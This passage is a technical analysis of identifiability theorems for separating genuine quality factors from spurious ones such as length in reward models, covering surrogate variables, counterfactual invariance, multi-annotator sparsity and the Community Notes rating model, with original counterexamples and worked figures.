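1. Both models fit the data, and the rival's Ẑ_C is independent of S. The pre-image under ψ_C of any set of recovered values must therefore have the same probability for every value of S.
2. If Ẑ_C does not depend on Z_S, every pre-image has the form B × 𝒵_S. Suppose instead that Ẑ_C does depend on Z_S. Then some small ball of recovered values has a pre-image that is not of this form.
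3. Divide that pre-image into the largest part of the form B × 𝒵_S and a remainder. The first part has the same probability for every S, because Z_C is independent of S. The remainder has positive probability, and by A1 this probability differs between two values of S. The total therefore differs too, which contradicts step 1.
4. Ẑ_C thus depends on Z_C alone. Since ψ is invertible, Ẑ_C must be an invertible function of Z_C.

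Step 3 also assumes that ψ_C is continuous and that every combination of factors has positive density at every value of S. The second assumption is an overlap requirement, and some natural surrogates violate it. For example, if S is the response's own word count, S = 300 rules out every response of another length, along with the factor values that produce those responses. Setting S to a word limit that people sometimes exceed avoids this problem.

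### How many surrogate values are needed

The argument comes from *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to train a classifier on labelled data from several domains and use it in a new, unlabelled domain. They call the factors whose distribution is fixed across domains "content" (our Z_C) and those whose distribution changes "style" (our Z_S). The domain plays the role of S.

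Kong and colleagues assume that all the factors are independent within each domain. Their first theorem recovers each style factor separately, under a condition on derivatives like the one in the 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues. It requires 2n_S + 1 domains, where n_S is the number of style factors. If length and agreement are the only style factors, five domains are enough, however many content factors there are. Their second theorem recovers the content factors as a group, under an assumption almost identical to A1. Its proof uses the first theorem to show that the content map is invertible.

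Ng and colleagues remove this step and the independence assumption, so they formally require only two surrogate values. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, also claim that two domains can suffice. They require content and style to be independent of each other but allow dependence within each group, and they recover both groups. Their theorem includes the same variability condition.

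Shrestha and Fu also consider the case where the numbers of content and style factors are unknown. With too many style coordinates, a model can put all the information into style and make content a constant, which is independent of S but useless for a reward model. They prevent this by choosing, among the solutions that meet their other requirements, one with the fewest style coordinates.

### Testing assumption A1

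The counterexamples from here on are original and do not come from the papers cited. The first uses the two websites above and the event that padding is between −1 and 1. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the probabilities are

- P(|L| < 1 | S = +1) = Φ(0) − Φ(−2) = 0.500 − 0.023 = 0.477,
- P(|L| < 1 | S = −1) = Φ(2) − Φ(0) = 0.977 − 0.500 = 0.477.

The event restricts padding, so it is not of the form B × 𝒵_S, but it has the same probability on both websites. A1 therefore fails, even though the distribution of padding clearly differs between them.

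Adding a third website does not solve the problem. If padding there is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the event |L| < 1 has probability 0.683 there, so it no longer violates A1. But the event 0.5 < |L| < 1.81 does violate A1, because it has probability 0.547 on all three websites.

Such a set always exists if the spurious factors are continuous and the number of domains is finite, although Kong and colleagues argue that one is very unlikely to exist when there are many sufficiently different domains. The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Given m probability distributions without point masses, each event has a list of m probabilities, and by the theorem the collection of all such lists is convex. It contains (0, ..., 0), from an impossible event, and (1, ..., 1), from a certain event, so it also contains their midpoint (½, ..., ½). For the m distributions of Z_S given S, this means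 that some event about the spurious factors has probability one half at every value of S. A1 is then false, whether or not Z_C and Z_S are independent.

This argument does not apply to a surrogate with infinitely many values. If the surrogate also satisfies a condition called completeness, it excludes every such event about padding alone. But it may not exclude events that involve both quality and padding, such as the event that Q and L are both positive or both negative. When Q is standard normal and independent of L, quality has the required sign half the time at any level of padding. The event then has probability one half whatever the distribution of L, so no surrogate that acts through padding can change that probability.

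A1 can hold for discrete factors. Suppose 30% of responses are good on both websites, and independently of this, 20% are padded on the first and 60% on the second. Separating good responses from bad ones is the only way to divide the four kinds of response into two groups whose probabilities are the same on both websites. For instance, the group "good and padded, or bad and unpadded" has probability 0.62 on the first website and 0.46 on the second. If half of the responses are good, however, this group has probability 0.5 on both, and the data are not enough to distinguish this division from quality.

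### Wrong factors that fit the data

A theorem's conclusion may still be true when one of its assumptions is false. In this case, the two websites with continuous padding also provide a counterexample to the conclusion. Let the rival's factors be

Q̂ = Q + L² and L̂ = L.

Padding has mean −1 on one website and +1 on the other, so L² has the same distribution on both, and Q̂ is independent of S. The map from (Q, L) to (Q̂, L̂) is smooth and invertible. L̂ depends on Q̂, but the theorem allows a non-spurious factor to influence a spurious one. The rival therefore fits the joint distribution of T and S perfectly, but at the same true quality, its quality coordinate is higher for responses with much more or much less padding than average.

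We could exclude this rival by adding a website where padding has a mean of 3, because the average of L² would be 10 on that site and 2 on the others. Requiring content and style to be independent, as Shrestha and Fu do, would also exclude it.

A second rival survives both remedies. Let the non-spurious factors be correctness Q₁ and clarity Q₂, independent standard normal variables that are also independent of L and S. The rival leaves padding unchanged and rotates the other two factors by an angle of L radians:

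Q̂₁ = Q₁ cos L − Q₂ sin L,
Q̂₂ = Q₁ sin L + Q₂ cos L.

At any fixed level of padding this is an ordinary rotation, which preserves the joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables. Q̂₁ and Q̂₂ therefore have the same joint distribution at every level of padding, so they are independent of L and of S. The rival's factors have the same joint distribution with S as the true factors, however many values S takes, so a rival whose mixing function undoes the rotation fits the data perfectly.

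Yet the recovered coordinates depend on padding. A response with Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 0 gets the following coordinates:

| Padding L | Q̂₁ | Q̂₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 0.28 |

A reward model that scores responses by Q̂₁ would rank this response well above average with no padding and well below average with a lot of padding, even though both versions are equally correct and clear.

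The rotation also removes useful information. Suppose the two websites supply the same number of responses. The average of cos L is then e^(−1/2) cos 1 = 0.328, and the average of sin L is zero. The best prediction of Q₁ from the recovered pair is 0.328 Q̂₁, so a reward model trained on the pair alone could explain at most 0.328², or about 11%, of the variance in correctness.

This alternative solution also fits the data that Kong and colleagues used to test their theorem. They simulated two independent standard normal content factors and two style factors whose means and variances differed between domains. Rotating the content by an angle equal to one of the style factors meets every requirement of their model, for any number of domains. Yet the R² between true and recovered content rose from 0.59 with three domains to 0.85 with nine. The theorem cannot explain this success, which probably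 arose because training favoured simple mixing functions over ones that include a rotation. The theory does not guarantee that training will do so on other data.

### Excluding the rotation with matched pairs

Von Kügelgen and colleagues change some of an image's style factors and train a network to give both versions the same content coordinates. In the running example, a pair would be two versions of one response that differ only in padding. Q₁ and Q₂ have the same true values in both versions, but the rotated values differ. For the response in the table, the squared distance between the rotated coordinates at L = 0 and L = 1 is 3.7. The rival Q + L² also changes between the two versions, so it fails to meet the requirement too.

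Their theorems require the content to be exactly the same within each pair, and every style factor must have some chance of changing. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. A network could match the pairs by giving every image the same coordinates. To prevent this, one version of the theorems requires an invertible network, and another rewards the network for spreading its outputs as evenly as possible. In simulations with five content and five style factors, the recovered representation predicted the true content with an R² of at least 0.98, even when content influenced style.

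Producing such pairs is harder in practice. In experiments with computer-generated images, von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hues in the settings used to draw each scene, and the resulting representation predicted the type of object with a score of 1.00. When they distorted the colours of the finished images instead, the score was only 0.42. They conclude that it can be difficult to change an image without affecting a specific factor. Padding a response carries a similar risk, because the extra sentences may also make it less clear or introduce mistakes.

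### Excluding the rotation without pairs

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, restrict the mixing function instead of using pairs. They assume that small changes in content and small changes in style always move the observed data in directions at right angles to each other, and they require the same of the fitted model. With this restriction, content and style do not have to be statistically independent.

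If the true factors obey this rule, the rotated factors break it. Increasing L while keeping Q̂₁ and Q̂₂ fixed requires turning the true content back by the same angle, so the text moves in a content direction as well as the padding direction. For the response in the table, this movement makes an angle of only 27° with the content directions if the text is represented by the three numbers (Q₁, Q₂, L).

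Right angles do not exclude the rival Q + L², however. With two websites and data consisting of the pair (Q, L), take

Q̂ = Q + L² and L̂ = L e^(−2Q).

The gradients of these two functions are (1, 2L) and e^(−2Q)(−2L, 1), whose dot product is zero. The map is invertible, and Q̂ is still independent of S. This rival meets every requirement that Timilsina and colleagues place on the fitted model, but its quality coordinate includes padding. Their theorem does not cover the example because its result for content also assumes the same variability condition as A1, which they describe as standard in the literature. They use the right-angle condition only to recover style.

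They also conclude that imperfect right angles affect the recovery of style but not of content. The rotation is also a counterexample to this claim. If the rotated factors are the true ones, their effects are not at right angles, and a method that requires right angles can return the unrotated factors, which mix padding into the content.

The table shows which added conditions exclude each rival in the website examples.

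| Added condition | Excludes Q + L² | Excludes the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A third website, with mean padding of 3 | Yes | No |
| Content independent of style | Yes | No |
| Pairs with the same content | Yes | Yes |
| Effects at right angles | No | Yes |

Right angles combined with more surrogate values would exclude both of these rivals, but might not exclude all others. Text is harder still, because an analyst has to represent it as numbers before measuring any angles, and stretching one coordinate of that representation can make a right angle wider or narrower.

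### Requiring only the same range

All these theorems require the distribution of content to be the same in every domain. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) shows that weaker forms of stability can be enough. One of its results requires only that each stable factor has the same minimum and maximum in every domain. Average quality could then differ between the two websites, as long as its range is the same on both.

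For example, suppose quality Q runs from 0 to 10 on both websites, while padding L runs from 0 to 5 on the first and from 0 to 10 on the second, and that every combination within these ranges can occur. A recovered coordinate Q + 0.1L then has a maximum of 10.5 on the first website and 11 on the second, and this difference shows that the coordinate includes padding.

The ranges alone would not exclude every nonlinear alternative. For example, if the possible values of (Q₁, Q₂) fill a disc, rotating the disc by an angle that depends on L leaves its range unchanged. In their strongest result, Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the mixing function is a polynomial and fitting a polynomial of the same degree. Only linear maps and shifts of the factors then remain possible, which excludes such rotations. If the ranges of the other factors vary enough, they then recover the stable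 group up to a linear map and a shift. Without the polynomial assumption, the conclusion is weaker.

This approach requires less stability but needs more domains. The smallest and largest values are also hard to estimate from a finite sample because they depend on a few extreme responses, and a normally distributed factor has no smallest or largest value.

### Independence and counterfactual invariance

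Ng and colleagues describe their recovered representation as counterfactually invariant, meaning that it would stay the same if someone intervened to change S. The term comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let T(s) be the text that would have resulted if S had been s, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if

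f(T(s)) = f(T(s′)) for all s and s′,

except possibly in cases with probability zero.

Independence is a property of distributions, so we can test whether f(T) is independent of S by comparing its distribution on the two websites. Counterfactual invariance is a property of individual texts, and we cannot test it directly because we never observe how a response would have read under the other website's word limit.

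The rotation shows how much the two properties can differ. The pair (Q̂₁, Q̂₂) passes every test of independence from S, but moving a response from the tight limit to the loose one adds 2 to its padding, which turns its recovered coordinates by 2 radians, or about 115°. Collecting more data or penalising dependence on S more heavily during training would not reveal the problem.

Veitch and colleagues point out that their independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and they call this gap a fundamental restriction of observational data. They still report that enforcing the conditions worked well in their text classification experiments. However, the later paper *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) concludes that conditional independence gives little assurance about how invariant a predictor is.

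Counterfactual invariance can help a predictor perform well when the data change. Veitch and colleagues consider a new dataset with the same causal structure but a different non-causal association between S and the outcome. Under certain conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error of any such predictor on the new data. If the text influences the outcome, one of these conditions is that any association between S and the outcome is purely spurious. If a common cause creates that association, the cause's effect on the outcome must also add to the text's effect without interacting with it.

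### Choosing the independence condition

Independence from S is not always the right necessary condition. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on whether the text influences the outcome Y or Y influences the text.

| How the data arise | Condition that an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|
| Y influences the text | f(T) is independent of S among cases with the same Y |
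| The text influences Y; S and Y may share a cause, and inclusion in the data does not depend on them | f(T) is independent of S |
| The text influences Y; inclusion in the data may depend on S and Y, which have no common cause and only a purely spurious association | f(T) is independent of S among cases with the same Y |

Human preference data normally belong in the second row, since annotators read the responses before choosing. The condition in that row agrees with Ng and colleagues' definition of Z_C. Filtering can move the data into the third row. For instance, if a developer discards comparisons in which a short response won, inclusion depends on both length and the choice.

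Film reviews illustrate the first row, because a reviewer usually forms an opinion before writing. Suppose 80% of reviews are positive on a website for long reviews, and 40% are positive on a website for short ones. A predictor that identifies every opinion correctly, scoring positive reviews 1 and negative ones 0, has an average score of 0.8 on the first website and 0.4 on the second. It fails the test of independence from S even though it does not use length.

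Training that enforces independence would penalise this predictor. One way to equalise the averages is to subtract 0.4 from the score of every long review. A long positive review then scores 0.6 and a short positive one scores 1, so the subtraction introduces a length bias. Comparing only reviews with the same opinion avoids this mistake, because the original predictor already gives them equal scores on both websites.

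### Valued factors that depend on the surrogate

If S is the word count, Z_C excludes even factors that people value, such as detail, when they are associated with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which also contain more words.

Any correlation with S, however weak, excludes a factor from Z_C, so detail is excluded whether its correlation with S is 0.05 or 0.9. Suppose the intended reward is the sum of detail and clarity, which are independent of each other and have equal variance, and only clarity is independent of S. Perfect recovery of Z_C would then capture half of the variance in the reward.

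An analyst who insists on keeping a coordinate for detail may get something worse. Suppose a looser word limit raises both detail D and padding L:

D = 0.2S + e₁ and L = S + e₂,

where the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent of S. Neither factor is independent of S, but the combination

D − 0.2L = e₁ − 0.2e₂

is. A model that must find one coordinate independent of S can choose this combination, which penalises padding. The combination is also counterfactually invariant to S, because changing the word limit alters the two terms by amounts that cancel. Adding padding without changing the limit still lowers the score. Invariance to a surrogate therefore does not guarantee invariance to the factor that the surrogate stands for.

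Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case with product reviews. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether such a dependence is spurious in a given application.

Kong and colleagues keep the changing factors instead of discarding them. They assume that each domain applies its own increasing function to an underlying factor whose distribution is the same in every domain. Inverting that function puts the domains on a common scale, so a response with more detail than 70% of those on its website gets the same value whichever website it comes from. The method must recover each changing factor separately, and their theorem uses 2n_S + 1 domains for this. The method also returns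 detail and padding as two unlabelled coordinates, and S can't be used to tell which is which because it changes both.

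## Replacing the surrogate with many annotators

A developer without a surrogate can learn from the differences between annotators. If one annotator rewards long answers and another ignores length, the difference between their ratings of a response depends on its length. In their second theorem, Ng and colleagues use such differences to recover the factors that all annotators use, which they treat as non-spurious.

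### The theorem and its assumptions

Annotator k attaches a reward R_k to each text T:

Z = h(T) and R_k = w_k · Z + ε_k.

Here Z is the list of n latent factors, w_k is annotator k's list of n weights, and ε_k is independent noise. Let J_k be the set of factors to which annotator k gives a nonzero weight. The aim is to recover the factors that belong to every J_k. The theorem treats the rewards as observed, although annotators usually only choose between two responses.

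The function h replaces the invertible mixing function in the surrogate theorem, and it does not have to be invertible. Text can therefore be discrete and contain details that affect none of the factors. The factors may also be correlated.

The theorem has four assumptions, which Ng and colleagues number A2 to A5. 𝒲 denotes the set of weight vectors that occur among annotators.

- **A2.** The distribution of an annotator's reward for a text determines its parameter η = w · Z. In symbols, KL(p(R; η) ‖ p(R; η̃)) = 0 implies η = η̃, where KL is a measure of difference that is zero only for identical distributions. Normal noise satisfies this.
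- **A3.** Some n texts have linearly independent factor vectors Z⁽¹⁾, ..., Z⁽ⁿ⁾. This fails only if some weighted sum of the factors is zero for every text.
- **A4.** 𝒲 contains n linearly independent weight vectors. This fails if nobody uses a certain factor, or if everyone weights correctness and clarity in the same proportion.
- **A5.** For every set J of factors that some type of annotator uses, and every nonzero vector v with one entry per factor in J, P(w_J · v = 0 | J) = 0. Here w_J is the list of weights on the factors in J.

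A5 requires that annotators who use the same factors vary continuously in how they weight them. For example, A5 fails if 10% of the annotators who use quality and length give length exactly twice the weight of quality, because then 2w_Q − w_L = 0 with probability 0.1 in that group.

Under these assumptions, the shared factors are subspace identifiable. A corollary adds two conditions under which they are also the non-spurious factors Z_C:

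1. Every annotator uses every non-spurious factor.
2. No spurious factor is used by every annotator.

### Three annotators

Suppose the factors are quality Q, length L and agreement A, and three annotators weight them (1, 2, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each annotator uses two factors, and quality is the only one that all three use. The weight vectors are linearly independent, so A4 holds.

An alternative model could replace quality with Q̂ = Q + L, or replace length with L̂ = L + Q. In either case, it has to reproduce the same rewards, so its weights must change.

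| Annotator | True reward | If Q̂ = Q + L replaces Q | If L̂ = L + Q replaces L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q + 2L | Q̂ + L | −Q + 2L̂ |
| 2 | Q + 0.5L | Q̂ − 0.5L | 0.5Q + 0.5L̂ |
| 3 | Q + A | Q̂ − L + A | Q + A |

The rival puts length into the quality coordinate. Annotator 3 doesn't care about length, so it has to be subtracted again, and annotator 3 then uses three factors instead of two. A limit of two factors per annotator excludes this rival.

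The second rival puts quality into the length coordinate. Annotators 1 and 2 already use quality, so they can correct for the change by adjusting an existing weight. The limits therefore can't exclude this rival, which is why the theorem recovers only the shared factors. A reward model that uses Q alone is unaffected, because this rival leaves the quality coordinate unchanged.

### How the proof works

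The learner looks for the model that best fits the rewards, subject to limits on the number of nonzero weights. No annotator may use more factors than in the true model, and the number of shared factors may not exceed the true number.

1. The true model fits perfectly and meets the limits, so any other best-fitting model must also fit perfectly. By A2, the two models then give the same η for every text and almost every annotator: w · Z = ŵ · Ẑ.
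2. Take n annotators with linearly independent weights, which exist by A4. Solving their n equations for Z gives Z = UẐ for some matrix U. By A3, U is invertible. The rival's weights are therefore ŵ = wU.
3. Each row of U is a formula for one true factor in terms of the rival's factors. Because U is invertible, we can pair every true factor i with a different rival factor σ(i) that appears in its formula.
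4. Suppose that an annotator uses some true factor whose formula contains rival factor j. The annotator's rival weight on j is a weighted sum of entries of U, and by A5 this sum is nonzero with probability 1. So everyone who uses i also uses σ(i), apart from a group with probability zero. The rival can't use more factors than the true model does, so annotators use σ(i) only if they use i.
5. Now let i be a shared factor and j a factor that some annotators ignore. Those annotators use i but not σ(j). If σ(j) appeared in the formula for i, they would have to use it. So it does not appear.

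The formulas for the shared factors therefore contain only the rival factors paired with them. The two groups are the same size and U is invertible, so each group is an invertible linear function of the other. The learner finds the shared group by checking which coordinates almost every annotator uses.

This result is stronger than subspace identifiability, because h in the relation Ẑ_C = h(Z_C) is now linear. A reward model that ends in a single linear layer can represent any intended reward that is linear in the non-spurious factors. Linearity also rules out the padding-dependent rotation that made the surrogate theorem fail, because no fixed set of weights could undo that rotation.

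Step 4 already shows that the rival has the same number of shared factors as the true model. So if "shared" means used by all annotators except a group with probability zero, the learner's problem does not need the separate limit that Ng and colleagues place on that number.

### The multi-task theorem behind it

Most of this argument comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023). They study learning many prediction tasks from the same inputs, such as predicting different properties of an image. Each task depends on a few of the latent factors. Ng and colleagues treat each annotator as a task.

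The original theorem recovers every factor separately, up to order and scale. It needs A2 to A5 and the further assumption that, for every factor j, the tasks that do not use j together use all the other factors. In the three-annotator example, this assumption holds for length, because annotator 3 ignores length and uses both quality and agreement. It also holds for agreement, but fails for quality because no annotator ignores it.

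The extra assumption fails in the same way whenever all tasks share a factor and at least one other factor exists, so the original theorem never applies to the case that interests Ng and colleagues. They drop the assumption and accept a weaker conclusion, which covers only the shared group. Lachapelle and colleagues had conjectured that without the assumption, some groups of factors would remain mixed together.

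In the example, applying step 5 to each pair of factors shows that the recovered length coordinate can still contain quality but not agreement, and the recovered agreement coordinate can still contain quality but not length.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated images of simple shapes, with labels that were sparse weighted sums of the true factors. The method recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated. A comparison method that ended with linear independent component analysis did much worse in that case, because independent component analysis assumes the factors are independent. Ng and colleagues report no experiment on their version for annotators.

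### A panel of annotators and a population

The exclusion of Q̂ = Q + L in the example depended on leaving the other factors alone. Suppose the rival also changes agreement:

Q̂ = Q + L, L̂ = L and Â = A − L.

The three rewards are now Q̂ + L̂, Q̂ − 0.5L̂ and Q̂ + Â. Each annotator uses two factors, as in the true model, and Q̂ is the only factor that all three use. This rival meets every limit, yet its "quality" contains length. (This counterexample and the calculations that follow from it are original.)

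The theorem doesn't cover the example because A5 fails, as it does for any finite set of weight vectors that includes one with two or more nonzero weights. This takes two lines to show. Let w be such a vector, with nonzero weights on the factors in J:

- Choose v = (w₂, −w₁, 0, ..., 0), using the first two weights in w_J, so that v ≠ 0 and w_J · v = 0.
- Then P(w_J · v = 0 | J) is at least the probability of w itself given J, which is positive, so A5 fails.

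This two-line check is also original, but Lachapelle and colleagues had already noted that A5 fails if any single weight vector has positive probability. They give a counterexample with the weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), in which a rival mixes all three factors but still uses only two for each task.

Drawing the three annotators at random from a continuous population does not help. If annotator 3 has weight c on agreement, the rival can set Â = A − L/c, and annotator 3's reward is Q̂ + cÂ. A5 guarantees that a mixture chosen in advance will fail for nearly all annotators. But a learner with a fixed panel fits the model after seeing the ratings, so it can find a mixture that works for those annotators.

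So the theorem applies to a continuous population of annotators who each supply unlimited data. Ng and colleagues state it for K annotators, but their proof averages over a distribution of weights. Lachapelle and colleagues explicitly assume infinitely many tasks in their theorem.

Larger panels can still be enough in some cases. A fourth annotator with weights (1, 0, 2) would exclude the rival above, because the reward Q + 2A becomes Q̂ + L̂ + 2Â. More generally, suppose four annotators use quality and length, each in a different ratio, and four others use quality and agreement, again in different ratios.

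In the rival's coordinates, the weight vectors of the first four annotators lie in a plane. If no coordinate is zero throughout that plane, its vectors with a zero entry lie on at most three lines, so four vectors in different directions can't all satisfy the limit of two factors. The first group must therefore use only two of the rival's factors between them, and so must the second. The one factor the groups share is then quality, up to scale. The learner must also require that all annotators share exactly one factor, because with a finite panel a rival's length coordinate could otherwise equal one annotator's whole reward, leaving no factor that everybody uses.

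A5 is thus sufficient but not necessary. Nobody has published a general result on how many annotators are enough to replace it, like those on how many auxiliary-variable values are enough in nonlinear independent component analysis.

### What the learner has to know

As stated, the theorem requires the learner to know the number of factors and how many of them each annotator uses, numbers that no developer has. The proof needs only the average number of factors per annotator, and Lachapelle and colleagues prove a version of their own theorem with this weaker requirement.

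With unlimited data, the learner could do without knowing the average number of factors per annotator. Step 4 shows that under A5, no other n-factor model that fits perfectly can have a lower average than the true model, so the learner could choose the sparsest n-factor model that fits perfectly. In principle, the learner could also find n from the data, because it is the rank of the table of each annotator's average reward for each text.

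Finite data make both steps much harder, because noise hides the rank of the table and no model fits perfectly. Lachapelle and colleagues replace the limits with a penalty on the size of the weights. Researchers usually choose the strength of such a penalty by testing which value predicts new data best, but they point out that this test is uninformative here, since models with mixed factors can predict just as well as the true one.

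The theorem also requires some weights to be exactly zero. If annotator 3 gave length a weight of 0.01, length would be a shared factor, and the theorem would no longer separate it from quality. Suppose length and the noise in the ratings each have variance 1, and length is independent of the other factors. To distinguish a weight of 0.01 from zero at the usual 5% significance level, the estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which takes about 38,000 ratings from annotator 3.

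A common reason for recruiting many annotators is to help a reward model generalize to the whole population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on that population. For a fixed number of annotators, the bound does not shrink to zero, however many examples each one supplies. For a fixed total number of examples, it is smallest when every example comes from a newly sampled annotator. But we could learn almost nothing from such a dataset about which factors any one person ignores, because it would have only one example from each person.

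### Biases that all annotators share

Suppose annotator 3 also likes long answers, with weights (1, 0.3, 1). Every annotator now uses both quality and length, so the theorem recovers the two only as a group. It no longer excludes the rival coordinate Q + L, even in a continuous population, because no annotator needs to subtract length from it.

A reward model trained on this group will use length. If agreement is independent of the other two factors and the model fits the average of the three rewards, it learns Q + 0.93L. The short, correct response from the start of the running example, with Q = 2 and L = 1, scores 2.93. The longer, weaker one, with Q = 1 and L = 3, scores 3.8.

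Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor which everyone considers would be indistinguishable from a true causal one, so they call the corollary's second condition necessary. More annotators of the same kind would not help, since each would add the same bias.

The rating system of Community Notes shows how much depends on having some people without the bias. On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, study the model at the core of the system. Leaving out constants and noise, the rating of note j by reviewer i is

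r_ij = q_j + u_i v_j,

where q_j is the note's quality, v_j is its political leaning and u_i is the reviewer's ideology. In the notation of Ng and colleagues, the factors are quality and leaning, and the reviewer's weights are (1, u_i).

For any number γ, replacing q_j with q_j + γv_j and u_i with u_i − γ leaves every rating unchanged. The choice of γ determines which ideology counts as neutral. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leanings, some choice of γ reverses their quality ranking. They conclude that no method can recover quality from ratings alone without choosing a neutral point.

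This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because its sparsity assumption fixes the neutral point. Suppose a tenth of reviewers have an ideology of exactly zero and the others vary continuously. Any shift γ ≠ 0 would make that tenth use two factors instead of one, so the limits exclude the shift and quality can be recovered.

Now suppose this tenth of reviewers all lean slightly right, with u = 0.5, and nobody is at zero. A search for the sparsest model will treat them as neutral and report q + 0.5v as quality. Gamba and colleagues use the example of a left-leaning note with quality 0.8 and leaning −1, and a right-leaning one with quality 0.6 and leaning +1. The sparsest model would give them qualities of 0.3 and 1.1, reversing their order. The ratings would be the same if those reviewers really were neutral and the notes had those qualities.

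The standard way of fitting the model, which penalises large parameters, sets the neutral point differently. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality and leaning are uncorrelated, this point lies between true neutrality and the average reviewer. The method therefore recovers the right order of quality in all cases only if reviewers are neutral on average. In simulations with an average ideology of 2, the theory predicted a neutral point of 0.80, and the estimates were 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the estimation method.

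Averaging requires the annotators' biases to cancel, while sparsity requires a group of annotators with no bias. Neither condition holds if every annotator likes long answers.

### When rewards are not linear

Rewards must be linear in the factors, but this requirement is weaker than it looks because the factors can be any function of the text. For example, if all annotators value length with diminishing returns along the same curve, we can define the factor as the value on that curve. Annotators can differ in how much weight they give this factor, but not in the shape of the curve.

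Suppose instead that each annotator has a preferred length m and likes a response less the further it is from m, with reward Q − (L − m)². Expanding the square gives

Q + 2mL − L² − m².

Apart from the constant m², this is linear in three factors: Q, L and L². Annotators disagree about the best length, but they all give L² the same weight of −1. The weight of Q relative to L² is also the same for every annotator, so nothing in the annotators' weights requires a learner to separate the two. It can combine them into a single factor, Q − L², which every annotator uses and which favours responses of one particular length.

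The same thing can happen in the model of Community Notes. Gamba and colleagues simulated reviewers whose approval falls with the squared distance between their own ideology and the note's leaning, v. The model then failed to recover note quality, even when reviewers were neutral on average. This may be because expanding the squared distance gives a term −v² that is the same for every reviewer. A model without that term will tend to treat politically moderate notes as better.

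Lachapelle and colleagues leave nonlinear predictors to future work, and Ng and colleagues prove their theorem only for the linear case.

### Values that only some annotators hold

Suppose the weights are still (1, 2, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1), but the third factor is now whether a medical answer warns about dangerous drug interactions. Annotator 3 is a pharmacist, and the other two don't think to check for the warning. The theorem discards the warning just as it discarded agreement, because the calculations use only the weights and not what the factors mean.

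This violates the corollary's first condition, because two annotators' rewards omit a factor that the reward should depend on. Ng and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a factor people ignore cannot in general be recovered, which is true when everybody ignores it. Here, the pharmacist's ratings contain information about the warning, and Lachapelle and colleagues' original theorem is designed to recover such factors.

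Leaving the warning out also distorts the weight on quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar caution that a reward model missing any one causal factor will have omitted-variable bias. For example, suppose the intended reward is Q + C, where Q measures quality and C measures the warning. Both factors have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because careful writers do well on both. The best linear prediction from quality alone is 1.5Q, because Q partly predicts C. If a new language model writes well but has no tendency to include warnings, the weight of 1.5 will be too high.

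Some researchers conclude that a reward model should keep the differences between people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating disagreement between annotators as signal rather than noise. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves the other 49% dissatisfied.

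Their own model has almost the same form as that of Ng and colleagues. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features that the model learns from everybody's choices, but the model doesn't limit how many features a person may use, and it keeps all of them. For a new user, it learns only the weights. In a test with 500 simulated users whose preferences were not in the training data, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly after ten examples from each user. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did no better than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that training on pooled choices had already removed the features that distinguish people.

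Personalisation does not remove a spurious factor such as agreement, because a model that learns what each user likes will also learn that some users like agreement.

### Is "shared by all" a good definition?

Ng and colleagues argue that recovering what annotators have in common helps in learning common human values from diverse feedback. Their definition is also practical because nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. It works well for personal quirks. If one annotator likes bullet points and another likes exclamation marks, the definition excludes both factors, but it keeps correctness as long as everyone cares about it.

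However, the definition depends only on which factors people use, not how they use them. If half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them, length has a nonzero weight for everyone and counts as non-spurious. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues simulate users who either like or dislike each of 13 features. All 13 are shared by this definition, even in the version where every feature divides the population in half.

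For the same reason, average preferences can't show whether a factor is shared. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin near zero for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Community Alignment. Such a margin could mean that most people ignore agreement, or that the preferences of those who like it and those who dislike it nearly cancel out.

Unanimity is also fragile. Suppose each annotator independently has a 99% chance of using correctness and a 90% chance of using length. The table gives, for each factor, the probability that the whole panel uses it.

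| Annotators | Correctness is shared | Length is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 500 | 0.007 | Practically zero |

With ten annotators, length has a one-in-three chance of staying in the shared group. Adding more annotators removes length but eventually removes correctness too, because one careless annotator is enough to exclude it. In the continuous population that the theorem describes, neither factor would be shared.

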